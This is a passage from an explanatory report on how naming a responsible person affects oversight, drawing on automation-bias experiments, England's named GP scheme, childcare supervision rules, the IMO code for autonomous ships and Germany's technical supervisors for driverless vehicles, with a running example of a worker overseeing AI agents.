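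These people were accountable for accuracy or performance, which probably matters. Bad decisions caused by a faulty aid would count against them on either measure, so they had a reason to check the gauges. Someone accountable only for speed has a reason to accept the aid's advice and move on. If Hana's manager asks only how quickly she closes alerts, she may investigate them less.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found a similar benefit in another task. Their 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable.

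Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Placing extra demands on some pilots to account for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them.

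Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case the feeling would not be what makes them check. The findings therefore don't establish that accountability works only when people feel accountable. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little to what they already expected, whereas students who have never flown have more room to change.

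Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. A manager who asks Hana on Wednesday what she checked on Tuesday may therefore get an honest but wrong answer, and would do better to look at the log as well.

A researcher was present in most of these experiments, and people may behave better in front of an authority figure. Wilkins tested this with 40 people who played a computer game alongside an automated partner with no researcher supervising. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with the partner and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The comparison can't separate the effect of expecting an interview from the effect of believing that nobody was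 collecting data.

Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know who their audience will be. But most employees know who their manager is, and may work out what that manager likes to hear. Nobody has established how long the benefit lasts, because most of the experiments were short. An overseer who expects questions in the first week may stop expecting them by the tenth if none come.

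### A named doctor for every older patient

England has tried naming on a far larger scale. Patients there register with a general practice and may see any of its family doctors, called general practitioners (GPs). From April 2014, the National Health Service (NHS) required practices to offer every patient aged 75 or over a named accountable GP. According to Lloyd and Steventon's *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care*, the named GP should provide continuity, coordinate the patient's health and social care, and make sure the patient receives all appropriate services. Patients could still see any other doctor in the practice. The NHS hoped that older people would see the same doctor more often and stay out of hospital.

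*Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*, by Barker, Lloyd and Steventon, compared people just under 75 with people just over it. The two groups are much alike, except that the rule applied only to the older one, so continuity of care should have jumped at 75 if the rule worked. This method, called regression discontinuity, avoids much of the problem that patients who get a service usually differ from those who don't.

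The researchers used the records of 255,469 patients at 200 practices. The share with a named GP rose from 3.5% just below the age limit to 79.8% just above it. They measured continuity as the share of a patient's GP contacts that were with the doctor the patient saw most, so a patient who had three of five contacts with the same doctor would score 0.6. Over nine months, having a named GP changed this score by 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02, which is consistent with at most a very small gain. The number of GP contacts and of referrals to specialists did not change significantly either. Patients had slightly fewer cholesterol tests, but a similar drop at 75 had appeared in the previous year's records, before the scheme began.

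The measure had some weaknesses. The records did not identify the named GP, so Barker and colleagues could not tell whether patients saw that doctor. About 15% of patients already had a perfect score, so their scores could not improve. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, the Department of Health objected that nine months was too short for the benefits to appear.

A longer study found no benefit either. Tammes, Payne and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care*, followed patients at 139 practices for two years before the scheme and two years after. They measured continuity on an index from 0, when a patient never sees the same doctor twice, to 1, when the patient always sees the same doctor. Average continuity fell from 0.434 to 0.403 among patients aged 75 and over, and from 0.422 to 0.397 among those under 75. The difference between the two declines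 could easily be due to chance.

Emergency hospital admissions rose in both groups, but more among the older patients, from 19.9% of them in the first two years to 26.2% in the second two. Tammes and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme contributed. Everyone was two years older by the second period, and two more years may well add more risk at 80 than at 68. The comparison also became less reliable in April 2015, when the NHS extended named GPs to patients of all ages, although the role was lighter for younger patients. This could have hidden a modest benefit in the scheme's second year, but it cannot explain why Barker's study found none, because that study ended before the extension.

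The scheme changed much less than its name suggests. Until 2004, patients had registered with an individual GP, and most practices' computers still listed one for each patient. Tammes and colleagues say the main change was telling patients who their listed GP was. That GP was not necessarily the doctor they preferred or saw most often. The standard letter said patients did not need to do anything, and the policy did not change how practices booked appointments. When a patient phoned with a bad cough, the receptionist could still offer the first free slot with any doctor.

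Practices also had to enter a code in the patient's record to show that they had notified the patient, and NHS officials could use the code to check compliance. By April 2016, practices had notified 97% of the older patients in Tammes's study.

### Separating the causes

Naming a person can tell them that a task is theirs, get them to agree to it, make them identifiable to others, and lead them to expect to be judged. Most of the cases combine several of these effects, so no single experiment can show how much each contributes.

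Meta's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of knowing that a task is yours. The named reviewers had made no promise, and nobody announced that their reviews would face extra scrutiny. But colleagues could see their names, so being identifiable may also have had an effect. The telephone calls in Singh's hospital study don't separate these two effects either, because the clinician who answered learned of the task and also became known to the caller.

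In the beach and corridor experiments, the person given responsibility also agreed to take it. The effects look much larger than Meta's, but a 75-point rise in the share of people who stop a thief can't be compared directly with an 11.6% cut in waiting time. To measure what agreement adds, a researcher could have some owners ask "Will you watch my radio?" and wait for an answer, while others say "You're in charge of my radio" and walk off. If bystanders stopped the thief equally often in both cases, managers could assign agents without asking for consent. If the bystanders who were asked stopped the thief more often, it would be worth asking Hana to accept her ten agents before the list takes effect.

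Schwartz and Gottlieb's *Bystander reactions to a violent theft* provides some direct evidence on the effect of being identifiable. They exposed 72 male Israeli students to a staged violent theft during what the students thought was a discussion. They varied whether the students knew how other bystanders were reacting and, separately, whether the others knew what the students were doing. Students helped less when other people shared the responsibility, but more when they knew that others were aware of their actions. Naming one person on a rota could make that person more likely to act for both reasons, since they no longer share the responsibility and everyone knows whose action to look for.

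Being identifiable probably matters only when somebody can tell whether the named person has done the job. The GPs were identifiable too, since patients had received their GP's name in a letter, but a patient who saw another doctor had no particular reason to think that the named GP had failed.

Expecting to be judged can improve monitoring even when one person is already responsible for the task, as it did for the students with automated aids. It also helped the pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, who checked about as much as people working alone once they expected individual feedback. The pilots are the main evidence that this expectation can fail to improve monitoring.

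One explanation for this pattern is that naming someone works when the task is bounded and the next action is clear, and fails when nothing else in the work changes. The person asked to watch the radio had to do so for a few minutes and challenge anyone who took it. Meta's reviewer got a message about one change and had to accept or reject it. The named GP had lead responsibility for a person's care for years, but got no message prompting them to act at a particular time.

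Two of the cases fit less well. The pilots had bounded tasks and clear actions, but making them accountable did not help. In Austin's corridor study, the men who let a folder be taken had promised to watch it and could see what to do. So a clear task is not enough if the person already expects to be held accountable or thinks the loss is too small to act on.

The GP scheme is also a single policy, however many patients it covered, and it differed from the other cases in more than the size of the task. Most of its patients already had a GP on file. Tammes and colleagues leave open the possibility that this is why it failed, and that the same letter might have worked in a country where nobody had an assigned doctor. A University of Bristol statement on their study, *Study casts doubt on effectiveness of named GP scheme*, raises the question of whether letting patients choose their named GP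 would have helped. A trial could separate some of these explanations by keeping the named GPs and changing the booking software at half of the practices to offer the named GP's appointments first. If continuity rose only at those practices, that would suggest the scheme failed because it named a GP without changing how the practices worked.

The effect of Hana's standing assignment depends on how the work reaches her. If the company enters her name beside agents 11 to 20 but the alerts still go to the shared inbox, she is in much the same position as the named GP. If the software sends agent 17's alerts directly to her, with a button to freeze the payment, each alert becomes a task she can finish. Slow changes that never trigger an alert need a similar task, such as an hour every Friday to go through each agent's log and record what she finds.

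## Childcare rules that tie each child to an adult

Hana's ten agents stay on her list until somebody edits it, but children at a nursery move from one adult to another all day, so a list that was right at nine o'clock can be wrong ten minutes later. Regulators usually start with a *staffing ratio*, the minimum number of adults for a given number of children. In the United States, each state sets its own ratios based on the children's ages (Child Care Aware of America, *Child Care Regulations*, 2025). A ratio ensures that enough adults are present, but each child must also be assigned to a particular adult to establish who is watching that child.

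### Three adults and 24 children

Suppose Rosa, Tom and Leila take 24 children, all nearly three years old, to a playground. Wisconsin requires one adult for every eight children of that age, so three adults are just enough. The state's rule, printed with an official commentary in the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Supervision and grouping of children* (2025), also limits groups of that age to 16 children, but not in outdoor play areas, so two classes can play together there. Rosa stands by the climbing frame, Tom by the swings and Leila by the sand table. A boy called Milo wanders behind the shed. Rosa and Leila assume he is at the swings, and Tom assumes he is at the sand table. The group still meets the 1:8 ratio, although no adult has been assigned to watch Milo. It would also meet the ratio if he left through the gate, because the three adults would then have only 23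 children.

A head count would come to 23 instead of 24, so the adults would know that somebody was missing but not who. If a child from another class had joined the group, they might still count 24. They also count only at intervals, so if they count every ten minutes, a child who slips away at a random moment will be gone for five minutes on average before anyone notices.

Dividing the playground into areas would help only if the areas covered the ground behind the shed as well as the equipment, so that one of the adults had a reason to walk round and look. Areas also do little to reveal that a child has left altogether, because Tom may see five children at the swings and have no way of knowing that there should be six.

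If Tom had a list of eight children that included Milo, he could look for all eight, find seven and know that Milo was missing. But Tom's eight may be spread over the whole playground, and when one of them gets stuck on the climbing frame, Rosa may be much closer. The adults therefore need to agree that whoever is nearest deals with an emergency, even if the child is on someone else's list.

Head Start, a US federal programme that funds early education for children mostly from low-income families, recommends a mixture of these methods. In an example from the Office of Head Start's *Active Supervision*, two teachers, Maria and Yasmin, stand at opposite corners of a playground and agree which children each will observe. Each keeps counting her own children, sometimes holding up fingers to show the other her count. When a child moves to a different part of the playground, the teachers signal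 to each other. Their playground is only 15 feet square, and in a large yard with a shed they would have to walk around to do the same job.

### The duties clause by clause

Texas puts the duty on the individual caregiver. The relevant rule is section 746.1205 of the Texas Administrative Code, *What responsibilities does a caregiver have when supervising a child or children*. Its first three clauses require caregivers to know which children they are responsible for, to know how many there are, so that they notice if one is missing, and to know each child's name and have information showing each child's age.

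The fourth clause requires enough supervision to keep each child safe, including being close enough and able to see or hear what the child is doing. Caregivers must decide how closely to watch based on factors such as the child's stage of development, the layout of the building and any hazards nearby. The fifth clause requires them to be able to intervene, so a caregiver separated from the children by a locked gate would not comply, even if they could see the children clearly.

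These clauses cover much of what Hana's assignment needed, including the power to act. But the section has no clause on when a caregiver's responsibility begins or ends, and it does not require anyone to divide up the children. If an inspector asked Rosa, Tom and Leila which children each was responsible for, all three could answer "all of them" and give the right number and names, so they would be sharing the 24 children as the three engineers shared an inbox.

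Wisconsin's rule, DCF 251.055, goes further by requiring the centre to have a procedure. Assigned workers must know the number, names and whereabouts of the children in care at all times. A count alone can miss a swap, as when Milo is missing but a visiting child keeps the total the same. If Tom has the names but not the whereabouts, he knows that Milo came in this morning but not that he is behind the shed. According to the commentary, the staff of each classroom must have a written or documented system for keeping track that also works during bathroom trips, emergency drills and outings.

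The rule requires a worker within sight and sound of the children, and the commentary bars centres from using video cameras in place of staff. It gives no reason, but somebody watching a screen in an office cannot catch a child falling off a climbing frame. Staff may use electronic listening devices for children under two asleep in cribs if they are near enough to reach the children and can hear the device over other noise.

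To keep the adults who count towards the ratio free to watch the children, Wisconsin also bars them from doing non-classroom duties at the same time. A worker preparing a snack still counts, but only if it takes no more than ten minutes and the worker could come at once in an emergency. At naptime the centre can count a cook or a secretary, but only if that person knows about the arrangement, has had the responsibilities explained and agrees to be available. When 3-year-olds are napping, one worker may supervise up to ten who are awake, and a second must be present as soon as the eleventh wakes up.

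Section 407.90 of the Illinois Administrative Code, *Staffing Structure*, requires an early childhood teacher to directly supervise each group of infants, toddlers or preschoolers. The centre assigns assistants to groups to meet the staff-to-child ratio, and the teacher also supervises the assistants. Assistants may take full responsibility for a group only in limited circumstances. For example, an adult assistant may run a classroom of children aged two and over without the teacher for up to three hours, if that is less than half of the hours the classroom is open that day.

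The rule puts a person in charge of every group, but a teacher with two assistants and 20 children still has to decide who watches whom. The teacher could be responsible for a child under the rule without it being clear whether an assistant has that child in view. A centre can fix this by listing which children in the group each adult watches.

Head Start's federal standards require appropriate supervision of children at all times (Office of Head Start, *Safety practices*). They also make all staff and volunteers responsible for ensuring that no child is left unsupervised. Sharing this duty can keep a volunteer from walking past a crying child just because the child is in another class. It can also cause diffusion of responsibility, which is probably why Maria and Yasmin divide the children between them before they start counting.

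### Supervision and attachment

Some rules assign a child to an adult mainly so the two can get to know each other. Head Start classes for children under three must have two teachers with at most eight children, or three teachers with at most nine. Under the Office of Head Start's *Center-based option*, each teacher must also have consistent, primary responsibility for no more than four children, to promote continuity of care. The office's *Primary Caregiving* describes this as a relationship-based practice in which the teacher is the primary source of information and care for the child.

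England has a similar duty. Its rules for nurseries require every child to have a *key person*, a member of staff who offers the child a settled relationship, helps fit the care to the child's needs and builds a relationship with the parents. The current edition, the Department for Education's *Early years foundation stage (EYFS) statutory framework* (2026), came into force on 1 September 2026, and the key person duty is not among the main changes listed on its page. Supervision is a separate requirement. Since 2023, for example, the framework has required children to be within sight and hearing of an adult while eating, but that adult does not have to be the key person.

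The two purposes call for different lists. If Tom is Milo's key person and goes home at three, he is still Milo's key person at four, but Leila must then know where Milo is. A parent who checked a wall chart of key persons at four to see who was looking after Milo would find the wrong name. Similarly, patients in England kept the same named GP whichever doctor treated them that day.

Still, a long relationship can make supervision better. In the playground example, Maria stands behind a girl called Felicity at the sand table because she knows Felicity throws toys without looking. A substitute with the right list and a correct count would not have known to stand there. Illinois tells centres to keep staff changes to a minimum so that children have consistent relationships with as few adults as possible. This should also help adults recognise when a child is about to do something dangerous.

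### Keeping the list accurate

The main way to check a list is a *name-to-face check*, in which an adult looks at each child and matches the child to a name. Wisconsin's commentary recommends using the attendance roster or something similar. The check takes longer than a count, but it reveals that a child is missing even when a visiting child makes the total correct.

Head Start staff do these checks when children move from one place to another. Before leaving the playground, two teachers, Maria and Yasmin, give each child a coloured circle to match with a coloured square on the ground, so an empty square stands out. They count the children, look over the playground and listen for voices. Yasmin then leads the line and Maria walks at the back. In the classroom, the children stand on the same colours on the floor, and the teachers count them again.

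When a child moves to another room, a check is not enough, because responsibility may move too. If Tom sends Milo to Leila's room to join the younger children, Milo also has to move from Tom's list to Leila's. Tom may cross him off when he goes through the door, while Leila never learns that he is coming. Leila could prevent this by confirming that she has Milo before Tom crosses him off. Milo would briefly be on both lists, which is safer than being on neither.

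By checking a roster each morning, staff can notice when a child hasn't arrived. Wisconsin requires centres to have a procedure for contacting a parent when a child is absent without notice. Most of these children will be at home sick, but if a parent says the centre's own driver picked the child up, staff know to search the vehicle. In December 2024, Ohio inspectors investigated a complaint about a centre in Springboro and concluded that a child had been alone in a vehicle for about five and a half hours, according to the Journal-News' *How often are child care centers sanctioned in Ohio* (2025). If staff had called the parents soon after the class began, the child might have been found within minutes.

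On buses, Head Start programmes must keep up-to-date rosters and make sure that no child is left behind in the classroom or on the vehicle. The federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, also requires at least one bus monitor on board, except in home-based programmes. The Office of Head Start's *Active supervision buses* suggests seating two monitors at the front and back, or a single monitor in the middle. Staff should check every seat before leaving a parked bus, and an alarm can sound from when the engine stops until the driver walks to the back to switch it off. The alarm makes the driver walk past every seat even when the driver is sure the bus is empty, but the driver still has to look. For other outings, Wisconsin requires at least two workers, one of them a teacher, when nine or more children go.

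The last handover of the day is to a parent. Wisconsin centres may release a child only to someone the parent has authorised beforehand, and the department recommends checking photo identification. A bus driver also needs the list of authorised people, because the driver may hand the child over. One 4-year-old on a Head Start bus was dropped off at the wrong stop with no authorised adult present and was alone for about seven minutes.

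When eight or fewer children are present at a centre, Wisconsin allows one adult to look after them if a second can arrive within five minutes to take over in an emergency. The centre must keep a signed and dated statement in which the second adult agrees to serve if needed and gives an address and telephone number. According to the commentary, centres should keep checking that this person is still available.

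### Lifeguards and water watchers

Lifeguards at a public pool each watch a zone rather than a list of swimmers, because people come and go and nobody takes their names. Neighbouring zones usually overlap so that two people watch the boundary, and a lifeguard coming on duty starts scanning the water before the one going off duty stops. Zones suit this job because a lifeguard can rescue swimmers without knowing who they are. The weakness of zones, as with Tom at the swings, is that a lifeguard who fails to see a child at the bottom of the pool has no list to show that anybody is missing.

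At a private pool party with a dozen adults and no lifeguard, each adult may assume that another is watching the children. Water-safety campaigns advise choosing one adult as the *water watcher*, who does nothing but watch the water for a short turn, often about 15 minutes, and then hands over to someone else. Many families pass a tag or lanyard from one watcher to the next, so that everyone can see who has the job and the next person has to accept it deliberately.

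### Where children are left alone

The largest official review of these lapses is *ACF Should Improve Oversight of Head Start To Better Protect Children's Safety* (2022), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services. It examined federal monitoring records from October 2015 to May 2020 for Head Start, which is run by the department's Administration for Children and Families (ACF). Of the 1,611 organisations that received Head Start grants, 19% had at least one adverse finding for leaving a child unsupervised. The reports behind those findings described 533 separate incidents.

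| Where the child was left alone | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On the grounds, such as in a classroom, bathroom or playground | 358 | 67% |
| Outside the facility, such as in a car park or street | 95 | 18% |
| On a bus | 80 | 15% |

The review did not count incidents by time of day, so its data cannot confirm the common advice that transitions are the riskiest moments. The bus figure fits that advice, since children spend only a small part of the day on buses and some never ride one. Many of the incidents on the grounds may also have happened as a class moved, for instance if a teacher took the class indoors and left one child in the bathroom. But a child could equally have been alone because a teacher briefly left the room.

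Such incidents are rare compared with the number of classrooms. The Office of Head Start's *Data Brief on Child Safety in Head Start Programs* gives an average of 74 citations a year for inappropriate supervision between 2016 and 2020, across about 20,100 locations and 63,900 classrooms. That is roughly one citation a year for every 270 locations. But a citation can cover several incidents, and the figures include only those the agency learned about.

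The inspector general's staff compared federal records with state records from Florida and Texas for 2017 to 2019 and found at least 130 incidents of abuse, poor supervision or release to an unauthorised person that nobody had reported to the agency. Only 29 of these concerned supervision, but the comparison left out all Texas licensing violations involving supervision. Among grant recipients with a finding in any of the three categories, 24% also had a finding for failing to report promptly. Some recipients told the agency they had misunderstood what they had to report or how soon.

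In classrooms where Head Start pays for only some of the children, the rules also did not require programmes to report an incident if the victim was a child with other funding. The Office of Head Start's later guidance, *Reporting Child Health and Safety Incidents*, extends the reporting duty to incidents in these classrooms that involve Head Start staff, contractors or volunteers. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists three of the review's four recommendations as open.

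State figures have similar problems. Vermont inspectors classed only 131 of 3,771 violations between 2022 and 2024 as serious, but when the state auditor's office reviewed 40 citations, it judged that 11 should have been classed as serious. Most of the problems concerned supervision or staffing, according to Vermont Public's *Vermont child care inspectors undercount 'serious' violations, audit finds* (2026). Inspectors sometimes chose the milder label when a centre had reported and corrected its own mistake. The deputy commissioner defended this as a way to get more centres to disclose their lapses, while the auditor said it did not appear to comply with state law. A centre that expects punishment for every report may stop reporting, but parents learn only about violations that inspectors class as serious.

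One centre in Florida shows how supervision can fail even when the ratio of staff to children meets the rules. In February 2026, inspectors at Luv-N-Hugs in Fruitland Park saw a worker changing crib sheets while partial walls blocked her view of an infant. In April, they found children left unattended and one worker with six children where the rules required two workers. On 12 June, they found that the centre met the required ratio, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida daycare found to have multiple child to personnel ratio, training, sanitary* (2026). The same day, a toddler left the centre and reached a busy highway, where drivers rescued him. The inspectors may have counted at a different hour, so the ratio could have been wrong when he left. But a caregiver can be distracted at any ratio, and this one told police that another child had distracted her, according to WFTV's *Fruitland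 Daycare Previously Found Non-Compliance for Inadequate Supervision, records show* (2026).

No study seems to have separated the effect of assigning children to particular adults from the effects of ratios, training and inspection. Child Care Aware of America cites research linking smaller groups and fewer children per adult to better health and safety, but that research concerns the number of adults, and a centre that can afford more staff may also train them better. Room layout matters too. Twardosz, Cataldo and Risley (1974), in *An open environment design for infant and toddler day care*, studied an open layout as a way to make children more visible to staff. The inspector general's review counted failures but did not compare centres that used lists with those that did not.

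A trial that compared incidents would be hard to run because they are so rare. The 533 in the review work out at about six a year for every thousand centres, so even a trial with a thousand centres would have few to compare. Researchers could get an answer sooner by running drills. They could take centres with the same ratios and similar training, and introduce written lists with name-to-face checks at a randomly chosen half. At an unannounced moment, a colleague would take one child to another room, and the researchers would time how long anyone took to notice. Until somebody does this, the case for lists rests mainly on reasoning like the playground example and on evidence from other fields, such as Meta's code reviews and the thefts at Jones Beach.

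### Enforcing the duty

States enforce these rules mainly against the centre, because the centre holds the licence. In Texas, each caregiver must know which children they are responsible for, but the permit holder must ensure that the centre meets every standard. The Texas Health and Human Services Commission's *Minimum Standards for Child-Care Centers* (2024) weights each standard from low to high by the risk to children if a centre breaks it. An inspector who finds a breach discusses it with the person in charge and sets a deadline for correcting it. The centre can ask for an administrative review, and can appeal if the state suspends or revokes its permit. When a report alleges abuse or neglect, a separate department investigates.

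Head Start can also withdraw funding. Its monitors class a violation as a "noncompliance", or as a "deficiency" if it is systemic or substantial. They base this partly on how many minutes a child was alone. An organisation that fails to correct a deficiency loses its grant. One with two or more deficiencies during a grant, which usually lasts five years, must compete with others for renewal. Before late 2020, a single deficiency was enough to require this competition.

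Closing a centre is less common. Ohio revokes about 20 childcare licences a year. The state proposed to revoke the Springboro centre's licence after the incident in the vehicle, also citing eight occasions when it had too few staff, but an update in February 2025 recorded that the centre had fully addressed its violations. CBS News' *California daycare remains open after children test positive for drugs, investigation finds* (2026) reported that California put 393 centres and home-based providers on probation between 2020 and 2025 for breaking health and safety rules. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Children suffered burns and beatings. Georgia calls it quality daycare* (2026) found that 350 Georgia centres kept their state quality ratings over a decade despite citations for seriously harming children or putting them at risk, so parents could not have learned of the citations from the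 star ratings.

Inspectors can also act when a centre has enough adults but the wrong ones in charge, a problem that a count of staff and children would not reveal. FOX6 News' *Brookfield, Mequon daycare centers shut down, licenses revoked* reports that Wisconsin revoked the licences of two Kiddie Academy centres after finding false training records. The state also found that assistant teachers had been supervising the groups in four of seven classrooms without a qualified teacher, and that one centre had asked a 17-year-old to work directly with children to help it meet the ratio. Her mother said she worked there as a receptionist and dishwasher.

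Individual workers can lose their jobs or face prosecution. After children at a California centre swallowed drugs that an employee had left in a bathroom, the centre fired the employee and the state barred her from every facility it licenses. The Florida caregiver faces a felony charge of child neglect over her supervision, and a court will decide whether she is guilty. Whatever the verdict, the centre still has to arrange for another adult to watch the rest of the group whenever one child needs a caregiver's full attention.

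## One person in charge at a time: ships, driverless vehicles and trading algorithms

Childcare rules mostly leave each centre to decide which adult watches which child. Regulators of ships, driverless vehicles and automated trading make more of these decisions themselves, partly because there may be nobody beside the system to notice that something is wrong. They set out what the person in charge must know and be able to do, and what records must exist afterwards.

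### A master for every ship

The master, or captain, of a ship has traditionally commanded it from the bridge. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted safety rules that also allow a master to command from land. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships with functions that software or people ashore can operate. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments can choose whether to apply it, and its provisions use the word "should". Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version will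 enter into force on 1 January 2032.

Under the code, each ship should have a human master even if software does all the steering. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and should have the means to intervene. The master can work from a *remote operations centre*, a site away from the ship where people operate some or all of its functions, but should be on board if anyone else is.

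On a crewed ship, the master remains master while asleep, and an officer keeps watch. Suppose a container ship called the Alma crosses the Atlantic with nobody on board. Its master works ashore, so Captain Osei can go home at six and Captain Lind can take command. The code allows several masters to serve on one voyage, but only one should be responsible for the ship at any given time. British guidance on remotely operated unmanned vessels, *MGN 703*, sets the same limit.

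Osei does not have to do everything personally. Remote operators can steer the Alma or look after its engines, and on a partly crewed ship they can share a watch with people on board, provided that everyone knows who has authority over whom. Remote operators need at least the qualifications required by STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training. They also need training in remote operation and must learn the particular ship and centre. A government may count remote experience as sea service when it renews a certificate, so a master could eventually stay qualified without going to sea.

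Under the code, the navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan that the master has supplied until the master approves it. People should also be able to override the system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Independence matters because a frozen program may not respond to a stop command that has to pass through it.

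The provisions on alerts would have helped the engineers with the shared inbox. An alert can appear on several screens, but only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence it. When that operator acts, the other relevant stations should show it. With a system like this, Ines and Paul could have seen the alert about agent 17 and that Hana had not dealt with it, but opening the alert would not have made it look handled. The master should also receive alerts. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship.

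Logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct everything the ship did, including remote commands and automated decisions, and investigators should be able to obtain them. The minimum storage period is 30 days, which is long enough to investigate a collision. If a fault builds up over three months, however, its early records could be deleted during that time unless the company keeps them longer.

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, reads the code as dealing with operational responsibility rather than with who pays for an accident or who goes to court. On this reading, operational responsibility depends on the master having enough information, time, authority and means to act. For example, international law requires the master to help people in distress, but Osei cannot lift anyone out of the sea from an office. The Alma therefore needs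 rescue equipment that works without a crew, and somewhere safe for survivors to stay.

### Several ships and one control centre

Osei's centre may also run two other ships, the Bela and the Cora. The code limits each ship to one master at a time, but its provisions on masters do not prevent one person from being master of several ships. Governments must instead judge whether the centre has enough people.

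Governments issue minimum safe manning documents, which set out the roles a ship needs, and a centre should have one for each ship it operates. The documents for three ships could each look adequate while relying on the same person. If each requires a qualified navigator in an emergency, and Osei is the navigator for all three, the centre has no navigator for the second ship when two are in trouble at once. The code therefore also calls for a plan covering watchkeeping and other tasks across the whole centre. Every government that issued one of the manning documents has to approve the plan, so if the Alma flies the Norwegian flag and the Bela the Danish one, both governments see how the centre divides its staff.

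The code gives the example of a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship, and says that adding a second may make it necessary to review the assumptions behind that approval.

Screens that show alerts for several ships should group them by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to another station. If a fire breaks out on the Alma, Osei can send the Bela's alerts to Lind while remaining the Bela's master. If the fire is likely to occupy Osei for hours, the centre should also transfer command of the Bela to Lind, so that Lind isn't handling alerts for a ship that somebody else commands.

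An abnormal situation affecting more than one ship, such as a failed satellite link, should count as an alarm. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A centre with one master for three ships could meet that standard on most days but fail when two ships need help at the same time.

### Germany's technical supervisor

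Germany has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads since 2021, in operating areas that the authorities approve. Each vehicle needs a *technical supervisor*, whom the country's Road Traffic Act, as published by its justice ministry, defines as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. Responsibility is therefore assigned for each vehicle, as it is for each ship at sea.

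Suppose a driverless shuttle bus stops behind a broken-down lorry and can get past only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle proposes a way round. If the supervisor judges it safe, they release the manoeuvre, meaning they permit it, and the shuttle drives itself round. A 2021 revision of the bill by a committee of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, required the supervisor to evaluate the alternative manoeuvre as well as enable it. The vehicle must also alert the supervisor immediately if its functions are impaired, according to *Germany*, the Library of Congress' summary of the act.

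The vehicle's registered keeper, often a company, must ensure that somebody does this job. The transport ministry's regulation on autonomous vehicles, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires a keeper who does not act as supervisor to appoint a suitable natural person and to provide the rooms and computer systems needed for the job.

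A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, electrical or automotive engineering. The manufacturer must have trained the supervisor on the vehicle, and the supervisor must hold a driving licence for its class. The authorities also check the supervisor's reliability using a certificate of conduct and official driving records, and anyone with more than three penalty points is disqualified.

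With the keeper's consent, a supervisor may use helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. Helpers need no degree, but the manufacturer must train them at least once a year, ending with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. A helper with the right driving licence may approve manoeuvres.

When a vehicle cannot continue safely, it puts itself into a *minimal-risk state*, typically by stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. Before ending this state, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. If a defect was the cause, the supervisor must take over driving manually until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle is endangering traffic, the keeper's staff must move it at once, and the investigation is done afterwards using the stored data. These rules make it harder for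 a supervisor to restart vehicles by reflex.

The keeper must store the number and times of released manoeuvres, along with commands sent to the vehicle from outside. It must also tell the authority promptly when it adds or replaces a supervisor or other responsible staff. If the keeper no longer has suitable people, the authority must revoke its permission to operate in that area.

### A company or a person?

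Bitkom, a German digital industry association with more than 2,300 member companies, wants the law to let a company be the technical supervisor. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026) proposes this as an additional option, so vehicle keepers could still appoint a person. The company's employees would carry out the various duties on its behalf.

Bitkom argues in part that the job combines tasks that need different skills. An employee who talks to worried passengers does not need the same knowledge as one who approves manoeuvres, and neither necessarily needs an engineering degree. Bitkom considers a general academic qualification poor evidence that someone can work safely with a particular driving system, and says that requiring one excludes capable staff.

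The other part is scale, because a fleet such as Waymo's runs day and night and no individual can supervise it continuously. A company can hire more people, divide the work and replace anyone who leaves while remaining the legal supervisor. Bitkom points to Britain, where the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" to take responsibility for journeys without a driver. The Act also gives people in the driving seat of other self-driving cars some immunity from prosecution.

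The case for keeping a named person, rather than a company, starts from what a supervisor does. If the shuttle stops behind the lorry, someone has to look at the road and decide whether it can cross the line. A control room may have twelve employees who could do that, and if a document names only their employer, it is unclear which of them should. The reliability checks would also need rewriting, because a company has no driving licence or penalty points.

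German law also allows more division of labour than Bitkom's argument suggests, since helpers without degrees can already release manoeuvres. If the shortage of engineers is the main obstacle, parliament could relax the qualification requirement and still require the supervisor to be a natural person. But under the present rule, one engineer could formally supervise a large fleet while helpers make all the decisions, and would then answer for hundreds of choices without having seen them.

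Bitkom argues, in a passage about liability, that its approach to fleet operators would prevent diffusion of responsibility. The approach would separate the operator's share of liability from those of manufacturers, keepers and intermediaries. That would help an injured pedestrian know which company to sue, but it would not tell the twelve employees which of them should respond to the shuttle.

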